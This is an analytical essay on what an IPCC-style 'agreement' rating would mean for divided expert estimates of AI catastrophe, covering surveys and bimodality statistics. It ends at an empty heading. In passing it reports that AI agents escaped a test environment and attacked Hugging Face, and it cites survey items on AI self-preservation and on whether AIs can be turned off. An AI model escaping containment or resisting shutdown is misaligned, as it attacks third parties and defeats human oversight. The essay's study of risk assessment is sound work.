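# What "agreement" should measure in confidence ratings of AI catastrophe risk when experts are divided

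## How an IPCC-style confidence rating works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change, its effects and possible responses to it. It condenses this research into findings, which are single statements of the form "X will happen by 2100", and rates how far readers can rely on each of the main ones. The rating depends on how good the evidence is and how much agreement there is. An assessment of the risks of artificial intelligence could borrow this scheme, but it would have to decide what "agreement" means.

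Suppose one chapter of such an assessment deals with AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control caused by AI. The chapter's authors have drafted a finding about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and they must write "low", "medium" or "high" agreement beside it. They have estimates from a hundred experts. Fifty put the chance at about 1% and fifty put it at about 30%. (These figures are invented, though published estimates spread more widely still.)

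Statisticians call a set of estimates like this bimodal, or two-peaked. A bar chart of how many experts gave each probability would have one peak near 1%, another near 30%, and almost nothing between them. The average is 15.5%, a figure that none of the hundred experts gave. A different hundred experts could have the same average with most of their estimates around 15%, and a reader who saw only the average could not tell the two groups apart.

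In the two-peaked group, the fifty experts near 1% agree closely with one another, as do the fifty near 30%, and all hundred think a catastrophe is less likely than not. "Low" seems the obvious rating for this group and may be right, but whether any of this agreement should count depends on what the rating is for.

### From evidence and agreement to confidence

The IPCC's rules come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), a short document for the experts who write the chapters. An author team first considers the type, amount, quality and consistency of the available evidence. Types of evidence include theory, data, models, an understanding of mechanisms, and expert judgement. The team then sums up the evidence as limited, medium or robust. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality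 work give consistent results.

Next the team rates the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. The instructions do not list things to consider for this rating, though they do for evidence.

The team must also write a "traceable account", the note's term for a passage in the chapter that explains how the team judged the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. A reader who doubts a rating can follow the reasoning there.

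The two sets of terms make a grid of nine cells. Confidence rises towards the corner where evidence is robust and agreement is high. What a team may publish depends on the cell in which the finding lands:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two terms | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two terms | Confidence or a probability |
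| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two terms |
| **Low agreement** | The two terms only | No explicit rule | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two terms |

"The two terms" means a bare label such as "limited evidence, low agreement". The note's list of cases gives no explicit rule for three of the cells. In a 2011 commentary on the note, members of its writing team advised authors to evaluate confidence in such cases whenever they can.

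The five levels of confidence are very low, low, medium, high and very high. Confidence is a qualitative judgement, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. Two teams that choose the same evidence and agreement terms from the grid may assign different levels of confidence, but confidence should generally increase with evidence and agreement. Reports should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and should explain why they include them. AI catastrophe would presumably count as such an area.

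Under the grid, the agreement rating in the AI chapter can determine whether a finding gets a confidence level at all. Suppose the authors judge the evidence to be limited, which is plausible for an event that has never happened. If they then rate agreement as low, they may publish only the evidence and agreement terms. If they rate it as high, they may be able to state a confidence level.

Expert opinion may also enter the grid twice. The note lists expert judgement as a type of evidence, so a survey with two peaks makes the evidence less consistent and can then lower the agreement rating as well. The writing team saw part of this problem and insisted in their commentary that agreement and consistency are different, because evidence can be consistent and still be poor. That distinction is useful when the evidence is temperature records or model runs, but much less so when a large part of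 it is what experts say they believe.

Other rules depend on how much is known about the quantity. If a variable is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or hard to measure, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to give only the two summary terms and no confidence level. If the direction of a change or its order of magnitude is known, authors should assign confidence if they can. As knowledge improves further, they can give a range, then the probability of an event, then a full probability distribution.

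AI catastrophe fits most naturally at the bottom of this ladder, because estimates of 1% and 30% differ by more than an order of magnitude. A team could argue for a higher step, since the note accepts expert judgement as a basis for a probability, and a formal survey of experts as a basis for a distribution or a set of distributions. But confidence should already be high or very high at both of those steps, and a team would have trouble claiming that when experts are split into two opposed groups.

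### When authors add a likelihood

Likelihood is a separate scale that assigns fixed terms to ranges of probability. It can describe a single event or an outcome such as a temperature rise within given limits. The last two columns of the table below show which terms cover the two groups of estimates in the AI example.

| Term | Probability | Covers 1%? | Covers 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | No | No |
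| Very likely | 90–100% | No | No |
| Likely | 66–100% | No | No |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | No | No |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Yes | Yes |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Yes | No |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Yes, at the edge | No |

An assessment can also use three other terms where appropriate: extremely likely (95–100%), more likely than not (above 50%) and extremely unlikely (0–5%). All the boundaries are meant to be fuzzy.

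The ranges are nested. "Unlikely" extends down to zero and includes the ranges for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". An event with a probability of 1% therefore fits all three terms, though it is at the upper limit of "exceptionally unlikely".

An agreement rating applies to the specific wording of a finding, and almost anyone can accept a finding that is vague enough. All hundred experts can accept "AI catastrophe by 2100 is unlikely", so a rating of high agreement would be correct, but it would hide a thirtyfold difference in their estimates. If the finding instead said "very unlikely", fifty experts would accept it and fifty would reject it, with no change in anyone's estimate.

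The guidance partly protects against this. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for findings general enough to reflect the evidence but "not so general that they lose substantive meaning". They prefer a full distribution or a numerical range to the words in the table when there is enough information. They also encourage authors to report the low-probability tails of a distribution, which can matter greatly when the harm is large or irreversible. They don't explain how to handle a distribution with two peaks, but a team that followed their guidance would report more than "unlikely".

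Authors should normally attach a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they then need not state the confidence level. The 2011 commentary sometimes allows a team to quantify a finding in which it has less confidence, provided that it states the lower level explicitly. The note forbids authors from using "about as likely as not", which describes a probability between 33% and 66%, to mean that they do not know.

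Confidence and likelihood used to be easier to confuse because the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report (AR4, 2007) gave confidence levels numerical values. In 2010, an independent review by the InterAcademy Council recommended that authors stop using that scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The IPCC's 2010 guidance made confidence purely qualitative to prevent this, as the working group co-chairs explain in the notes that accompany the IPCC's *Annex A*. The reviewers also wanted probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. An AI chapter would have difficulty meeting either condition, and it would at least need to define "catastrophe" before giving a probability.

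### Whose agreement?

Mastrandrea and colleagues never define agreement. They use the word in their account of confidence, in the instructions for the traceable account and in the grid, without saying who has to agree with whom. They tell author teams to decide early where the chapter should describe a range of views and where it should give a collective view. They also suggest that members write down their own assessments before the group discusses them, since groups tend to converge on an expressed view and grow overconfident in it. This advice covers how a team reaches its judgement, but not what the agreement rating measures.

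The earlier guidance, used for AR4, defined agreement as "the level of concurrence in the literature on a particular finding", according to the co-chairs' comparison in the IPCC annex. In AR4, the working group on mitigation, the reduction of emissions, relied on evidence and agreement. The group on climate impacts and adaptation combined confidence with likelihood, and the group on physical science mostly used likelihood. The 2010 guidance was an attempt to bring all three groups under one approach. It made evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding and expanded the treatment of evidence, which in AR4 had covered only the amount, but it dropped the definition of agreement. The co-chairs list the main changes but don't explain why the definition was dropped.

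The 2011 commentary redefined agreement as a measure of consensus across the scientific community on a topic, not just within the author team. It then gave a second explanation: agreement indicates, for example, how far a finding follows from established, competing or speculative scientific explanations.

These two glosses can give different ratings for the same finding. If all hundred experts gave 30%, and all relied on the same untested argument about how advanced AI systems would behave, agreement would be complete on the first gloss, which measures how many experts accept a finding. The rating should be lower on the second gloss, which measures the scientific standing of the reasons for the finding, because the explanation would still be speculative. Applying the second gloss therefore comes close to rating the evidence again.

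The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its sixth assessment cycle. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of how authors used the guidance's language in three special reports after AR5, notes criticism that earlier use had been inconsistent and that the distinctions between the framework's three scales remained unclear. A definition in a commentary does not bind the people who assign the ratings, so what the ratings measure in practice is a separate question.

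The 2010 note still appears to be in force for the seventh cycle. The IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025) includes a proposal from the Panel's chair for a workshop on assessment methods, partly to recommend how systematic reviews, which search and appraise studies by an explicit protocol, could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), written to prepare participants for that workshop in February 2026, cites the 2010 note as the current guidance. It describes confidence as resting on the quality of evidence and "the degree of agreement in the literature", and adds that authors make these judgements. This returns to AR4's meaning of agreement, which the commentary had replaced fifteen years earlier with consensus across the scientific community. The IPCC has not endorsed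 the workshop paper, so it does not settle the definition officially, but it shows that people at the centre of the organisation, including its chair, read "agreement" differently from the team that wrote the guidance.

Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, recommend an updated framework for evidence on the effects of past climate policies in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a January 2026 preprint. They argue that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a transparent and replicable process, and they would base the statements on systematic reviews. The framework remains a proposal, and any revision for this cycle would now come late. The working groups are already writing or preparing to review their first drafts, while governments still dispute when the reports should appear, according to UA.News' *Науковці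 IPCC продовжать роботу над звітами попри глухий кут*, which relays Climate Home News. In a 2025 proposal, the chair had warned that procedural changes are harder to apply retrospectively.

An AI assessment that copied the scheme today would therefore use the word "agreement" without a settled meaning. It could mean agreement within the team writing the assessment, which is the easiest kind for the team to observe but which the commentary rejects as too narrow. It could mean agreement in the published literature, as in AR4 and again in the workshop paper. Or it could mean agreement between rival research communities. This last reading applies the commentary's phrase about the scientific community to a field that may have more than one, each of which may have its own explanation of what AI will do.

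The hundred experts could get a different rating under each meaning of agreement. An IPCC chapter has between ten and twenty authors, and if nearly all of them came from the 1% group, they could in good faith report high agreement among themselves. The literature might mostly support the other group, if people who worry about catastrophe write more papers about it than those who don't. A comparison of the two groups would show that they are far apart, however closely the members of each group agree with one another.

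## What surveys show about the split over AI catastrophe

The hundred experts whose estimates peaked at 1% and 30% were invented. Real experts also disagree about AI catastrophe, and commentators often describe them as "divided" or "polarised", words that fit at least three different patterns.

Estimates may be spread widely, with some experts at every level from near zero to near certainty. They may instead have a low median (the middle estimate) and a long tail, where most experts give small figures and progressively fewer give larger ones, which pulls the average well above the median. Or they may form two clusters with few estimates between them, which is the only one of these patterns with two peaks.

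All three patterns can run from 0% to 100%, so the highest and lowest estimates can't distinguish them. The patterns differ in how many people give estimates in the middle. An author team could defensibly write "low agreement" in every case, but it should report two opposing views only if the estimates form two clusters.

### Estimates from well-known people

Lists of famous people's estimates often do look two-peaked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, introduces the subject with 99% from Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, both prominent AI researchers. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for a person's probability of AI catastrophe.)

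More estimates appeared in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned about extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his estimate alongside roughly 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

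These estimates differ in time frame and conditions. Hubinger's covers a decade, Irving's has no stated time limit, and Williams's covers three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Details can also change when estimates are reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) uses "within the next decade" in its main text but "this decade" in the summary above it.

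How people get onto such lists is a bigger problem. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. They include Irving and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more willing to take part, and that safety teams were overrepresented.

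Journalists seldom interview people for putting the risk at 4% or for thinking the question has no sensible answer. A list of quoted views can show that some well-informed people hold extreme views, but not how common those views are. A gap in the middle of the list may only reflect whom journalists quote.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability, with no time limit, that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

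The survey put the question to some of its respondents, and 1,321 answered. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. At most about one researcher in twenty gave an estimate above 70%, so an estimate of 99% is well outside the usual range.

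The mean is more than three times the median, as one would expect with a long tail. A simple curve fits these figures. It comes from the beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and has the survey's mean and standard deviation (its parameters are about 0.25 and 1.31). The curve falls all the way from 0% to 100%, with no second peak. Its median is about 4.6%, close to the survey's 5%, and about 5% of the distribution lies above 70%, which also matches the survey.

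The answers could still have more than one peak. If 70% of researchers were close to 3% and the other 30% were scattered widely around 47%, the mean would be the same and the spread could be too. But a single group could also explain the summary figures. The individual answers are public, so anyone can formally test them for two peaks.

The chart's scale also affects how divided experts appear. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Hanania, discusses a 2022 chart of experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. The estimates run from 0.1% to 100% and fall roughly evenly along a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. If they fell perfectly evenly, a third of experts would be between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third above 10%. The median would be about 3% and the mean about 14%. On an ordinary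 scale, the same estimates would form a tall peak near zero with a long tail, and they would not form two clusters on either scale.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same general question. AI Impacts also combined 1,489 respondents' answers to three versions of the question, and found that 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania adds that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%.

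These results look remarkably like those of the invented group with its two peaks, until one counts the people in the middle:

| | Invented two-peaked group | Fourth AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| 25th percentile | 1% | 1% |
| 75th percentile | 30% | 25% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 50% | 51% |
| Share giving from 10% to just under 25% | 0% | 25% |

In the survey, a quarter of the researchers (51% minus 26%) gave estimates in a range that the invented group leaves empty. The full distribution could still have a shallow dip, but it has no empty gap between a group near 1% and a group near 30%. Hanania concludes from the quartiles that the field "can't agree on anything". That is a fair comment on the spread, but it would be wrong to infer two opposing blocs.

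Many optimists and pessimists also take the other side's scenario seriously. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 59% of net pessimists, who considered bad outcomes more likely than good ones overall, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Of the net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

### Non-response and round numbers

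Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its fourth survey did not respond. It emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 51% who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were about 760 people, out of nearly 20,000 invitations. In principle, the nonrespondents could hold almost any mix of views.

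Critics disagree about which way this tilts the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Those researchers might give low estimates of risk, but they might also give high ones, because very capable AI could be more dangerous. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the leader of the surveys replied that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the surveys' robustness.

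Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its fourth sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Those researchers' estimates dominated the news in September 2026, so the survey and the headlines reflect the views of largely different groups.

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, answering an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event, gave an average of 50.5%, about three times the average among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI risk are presumably more worried than most, but the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges to choose from instead of asking for a number, and ran their survey more than two years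 later.

Non-response can change the distribution of answers as well as the average. If people with strong views in either direction are more likely to reply, a survey will exaggerate the split. If people who find the question silly don't reply, the survey will understate or miss a real cluster of estimates near zero. Both could happen at once in a survey with a 10% response rate.

People also tend to answer with round numbers like 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% rather than 7% or 43%, so a detailed bar chart will have several spikes that come from this habit. Spikes at 1% and 10% are therefore not evidence of two camps. An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret because it may mean an even chance or "I have no idea". Survey respondents are free to use the middle of the scale to mean they don't know, but IPCC authors are not.

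Because respondents tend to give round numbers, a few different answers can also move the median a lot. The median on the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the fourth survey, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In the fourth survey, 51% of the combined answers were 10% or higher. Had 2% of respondents written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording, so for one wording the median was already at least 10%. Concern probably rose a little, but it is unlikely to have doubled in a year.

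AI systems' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 large language models, and the middle 90% of their estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk considers it plausible that the models are reproducing an average of what people have written, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. An author team could therefore overstate expert agreement in its rating if it asked a model how far experts agree or counted models as extra respondents.

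### Field's two sets of beliefs

Field's survey is the most direct attempt to find two camps. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those emailed were authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported the study. By Field's count, 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

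Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. The averages for five of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 3.92 |
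| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.39 |

Safety researchers firmly disagree that the risks are overstated, while academics and people in industry lean slightly towards agreeing. But all three groups agree that technical researchers should be concerned, and the gap between them on that statement is much smaller. The same experts therefore look divided or fairly united depending on which statement an assessment uses as its finding.

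Overall, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that the loudest warnings are exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on the problem.

The averages for safety researchers rest on very few people. If 86 respondents stated their profession, Field's percentages for each profession correspond to whole numbers of people, including eight safety researchers. All nine of that group's averages are consistent with seven people answering (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, and 4.71 is 33 divided by 7). Most of the safety researchers also came through a single fellowship, so their near-unanimity, though real, may reflect the views of one small network.

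Field infers two world views from correlations between survey answers. People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to expect that AIs will be tools without goals and that we can always turn them off. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People who expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives tended to say that researchers should be concerned. Field calls this the "uncontrollable agent" view.

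These clusters group statements, and the experts themselves may not fall into matching groups. Height and weight are correlated even though people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. Experts' answers would be correlated in the same way if their views were spread evenly from relaxed to very worried. The links between statements can also be weak. Field linked two statements whenever their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

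The standard deviations of the ratings on each statement, which range from 1.03 to 1.32, also don't settle whether the experts split into two groups. If half the respondents had answered 1 and half had answered 5, the standard deviation would be 2, so the experts are not evenly divided between the ends of the scale. An even split between 2 and 4 would give a standard deviation of 1, so the data could contain a milder split of that kind.

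Despite its title, Field's study reports no probability estimates. A respondent who strongly agrees that researchers should be concerned might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% or at 60%, because even 2% would be alarming. The study can therefore show which beliefs tend to occur together, but not whether estimates of the chance of catastrophe have two peaks.

Field thinks experts disagree because many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those fairly familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

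Worry may lead people to read about safety at least as much as reading leads them to worry, and the survey can't separate the two effects. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages: three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to establish an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, but the result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation.

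### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares experts with "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an earlier FRI tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. But Kauk notes that the estimates of superforecasters and domain experts in the tournament differed by roughly a factor of ten, so no single figure could represent both groups.

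A tenfold gap between two groups is the best evidence so far of something like two positions, but it doesn't guarantee that their combined estimates have two peaks. If estimates within each group also vary by a factor of ten or more, the groups overlap and the combined estimates can form one broad hump. FRI later held a structured debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, which is relevant to why the two sides differ.

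FRI's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys the same kinds of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) separates disagreement between experts from each expert's stated uncertainty about their own forecast. Across all the panel's questions, each accounts for about half of the total variation. Surveys that collect one number per person miss the experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Two experts who answer 2% and 15% look far apart, but if each considers anything from 1% to 30% reasonable, they disagree much less than their answers suggest.

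On another question, the panel's forecasts were widely spread but showed no obvious split. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The 2026 review of forecasting methods gives the panel's lower and upper quartiles as 30% and 81%, which puts the median near the centre of that range.

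For catastrophe, the most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The forecasts depended on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. These are the medians for experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
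|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Medians can't show whether answers cluster around more than one value, but these suggest where some of the spread elsewhere may come from. Suppose two experts accept both figures for 2100 and treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. One thinks rapid progress is 90% likely and puts the overall risk at 9.2%. The other thinks it is 10% likely and puts the overall risk at 2.8%. Their estimates differ by a factor of about three, even though they agree on how dangerous AI would be at either speed.

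Superforecasters aren't always less worried than experts, either. They gave a median probability of 70% to a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, while the experts' median was 62%. The gap in the earlier tournament therefore doesn't reflect a general tendency of superforecasters to play down harm from AI.

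Several surveys report figures of about 10%, but for different outcomes and periods, so plotting them on one chart would suggest agreement that they don't show. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 10% is the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment at any time. In the FRI panel, it is the median for mass deaths by 2100 if progress is rapid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, where a loss of more than $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe.

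### After the incidents of summer 2026

All of these surveys were conducted before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fourth AI Impacts survey was published two months after the attack, but its answers had been collected well over eighteen months before publication.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small later survey in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of the respondents, 30.4% considered it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% considered it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% considered it not at all plausible. On the long-term effect of AI on humanity, 48.5% expected it to be fairly good or very good, and 9.7%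 expected it to be extremely negative.

Playtech adds that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. Both figures can be correct if the second includes people who wanted a halt.

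None of this shows how the incidents changed estimates of catastrophe. Cybernews asked about plausibility, which doesn't correspond to any particular probability, and it has no earlier answers from the same people to compare. Repeating the AI Impacts or FRI questions would be far more informative.

### How polarised are the experts?

The AI Impacts results don't show researchers polarising over time, in the sense of leaving the middle for both ends. Between 2023 and the end of 2024, the median and the mean both rose, which suggests a modest shift towards concern. Asked in the fourth survey which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace grew from 5% to 9%.

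The case that AI researchers as a whole are polarised is weak if "polarised" means that their estimates form two peaks. The estimates have a wide spread and a long upper tail, but many are in the middle. An author team could cite this spread to justify "low agreement" on the size of the risk without claiming that there are two camps.

Smaller groups may still be far apart. Safety researchers make up about a tenth of Field's sample, and in a survey of conference authors, a group of that size could fall in the upper tail without forming a separate peak, even if its members agreed closely. An assessment that consulted fifty safety researchers and fifty other machine-learning researchers might well find two peaks, while a survey of everyone who publishes at NeurIPS might find one, even if nobody's views changed between the two.

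## Scoring agreement when estimates have two peaks

An author team has to rate agreement among its experts' estimates as "low", "medium" or "high", but the IPCC offers no formula for this. Several statistical measures could help. A simpler version of the invented two-peaked group, a split panel with ten experts at 1% and ten at 30%, shows where each measure goes wrong.

For comparison, a second invented panel of twenty gives estimates of 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25, 32, 42 and 61%. These have one peak at the low end and a long tail above it.

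| Estimate | Split panel | Long-tailed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 10 experts | 3 experts |
| 5% to 20% | 0 experts | 12 experts |
| Above 20% | 10 experts | 5 experts |

### Why the standard deviation can't tell the panels apart

Both panels have a mean of 15.5% and a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points, so any rule that uses only these two figures will give both panels the same rating. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In the split panel, every expert is exactly 14.5 points from the mean. In the other panel, the one expert at 61% accounts for almost half of the total squared distance.

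The standard deviation can even rank two groups in the wrong order. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) compares two groups of six people on a scale from −1 to 1. One group is spread evenly from end to end, and its squared distances from the mean add up to 2.8. The other has three people at −0.5 and three at 0.5, and its total is 1.5, although it has two clear camps. If the members of each camp converge on their camp's average, the standard deviation falls, and a team that relied on it would report growing agreement. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) rejects variance, the square of the standard deviation, as a measure of polarisation for this reason.

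### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient tries to detect two peaks from the shape of the distribution:

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and it is positive when the long tail is on the right. Kurtosis is the same average with fourth powers, so a few very distant values make it large. An even spread has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8, which gives a bimodality coefficient of 1/1.8, or about 0.555. Analysts conventionally read a higher coefficient as a sign of two peaks.

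The split panel has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1, so it scores 1, the maximum. The long-tailed panel has a skewness of 1.76 and a kurtosis of 5.64, so it scores 0.73, well above the threshold, even though it has only one peak. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) gives a version with corrections for small samples, which lowers the scores to 0.77 and 0.63, but both panels still count as two-peaked.

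Skewness causes the false alarm because the formula squares it in the numerator. The gamma distribution, a standard family of curves with one peak and a long right tail, is an example. With shape k, its squared skewness is 4/k and its kurtosis is 3 + 6/k, so a shape of 0.5 scores (8 + 1)/15, or 0.60. A shape of 1 scores 5/9, the same as the even spread, and every shape below 1 scores higher.

Estimates of AI catastrophe are skewed in this way. The one-peaked beta curve with the same mean and standard deviation as AI Impacts' 2023 survey would score about 0.76. A team that applied the coefficient to such a survey could easily mistake a long tail for two camps. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025), which compares several measures on artificial data, finds that the coefficient often classifies skewed one-peaked distributions as strongly bimodal. In an example by Pfister and colleagues, a skewed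 distribution with one peak scores higher than a similar distribution with two.

### Hartigan's dip test

The dip test uses a running total, the share of experts whose estimates are at or below each value. For a one-peaked distribution, the running total gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the one-peaked curve whose largest vertical gap from the experts' running total is as small as possible. *Sparse clusterability* defines the dip as the size of that gap.

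In the split panel, the running total jumps from 0 to 0.5 at 1% and from 0.5 to 1 at 30%. A one-peaked curve can jump only at its peak, so it must pass smoothly through at least one of these two jumps. The closest fit passes halfway up that jump, which leaves a gap of 0.25, the largest dip any distribution can have.

The long-tailed panel has a dip of 0.05. In a one-peaked sample of 200, the dip exceeds 0.037 by chance about one time in twenty, according to *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions*. That threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so for twenty experts it is about 0.1. The dip test therefore separates the two panels correctly.

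Round numbers can distort the dip test, though. The long-tailed panel's dip comes entirely from two pairs of identical answers, at 5% and 7%. If a tenth of the people in a large survey wrote "5%" and another tenth wrote "10%", the dip would be at least 0.05. That is far above chance in a sample of a thousand, so the test would reject a single peak merely because people like round numbers. Anyone who ran it on the AI Impacts answers would first need to spread each round answer over nearby values.

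The test can also miss real camps. A simulation in *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* drew 15,500 values from each of two bell curves, and the test reliably detected two peaks only once the centres were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. When two equal bell curves are less than two standard deviations apart, their sum has only one peak. A single peak is therefore weak evidence that a field has a single school of thought.

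Pfister and colleagues suggest using the dip test and the bimodality coefficient together and trusting the results most when they agree. If the results conflict, Pfister and colleagues recommend checking skewness and kurtosis separately and looking at a chart of the data.

### Agreement on ordered scales

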